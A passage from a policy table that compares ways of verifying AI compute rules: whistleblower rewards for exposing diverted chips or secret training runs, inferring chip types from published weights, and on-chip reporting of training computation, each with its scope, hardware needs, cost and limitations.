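| Whistleblower rewards | Finding diverted chips and hidden customers; could extend to secret training runs | Anything the informant knows or copies | None | Low for taxpayers if fines fund the awards | Depends on an insider coming forward |
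| Analysis of published weights | Identifying the type of chip a developer used | Hardware traces in weights already made public | None | Low compared with monitoring data centres | Works only on published models and does not prove a violation |
| Chip reports on computation | Verifying limits on large training runs | From a single total to detailed activity | None if the chip only reports; extensive if it enforces a limit | Unknown for a tamper-resistant system | Nobody has built a reliable version for large clusters |
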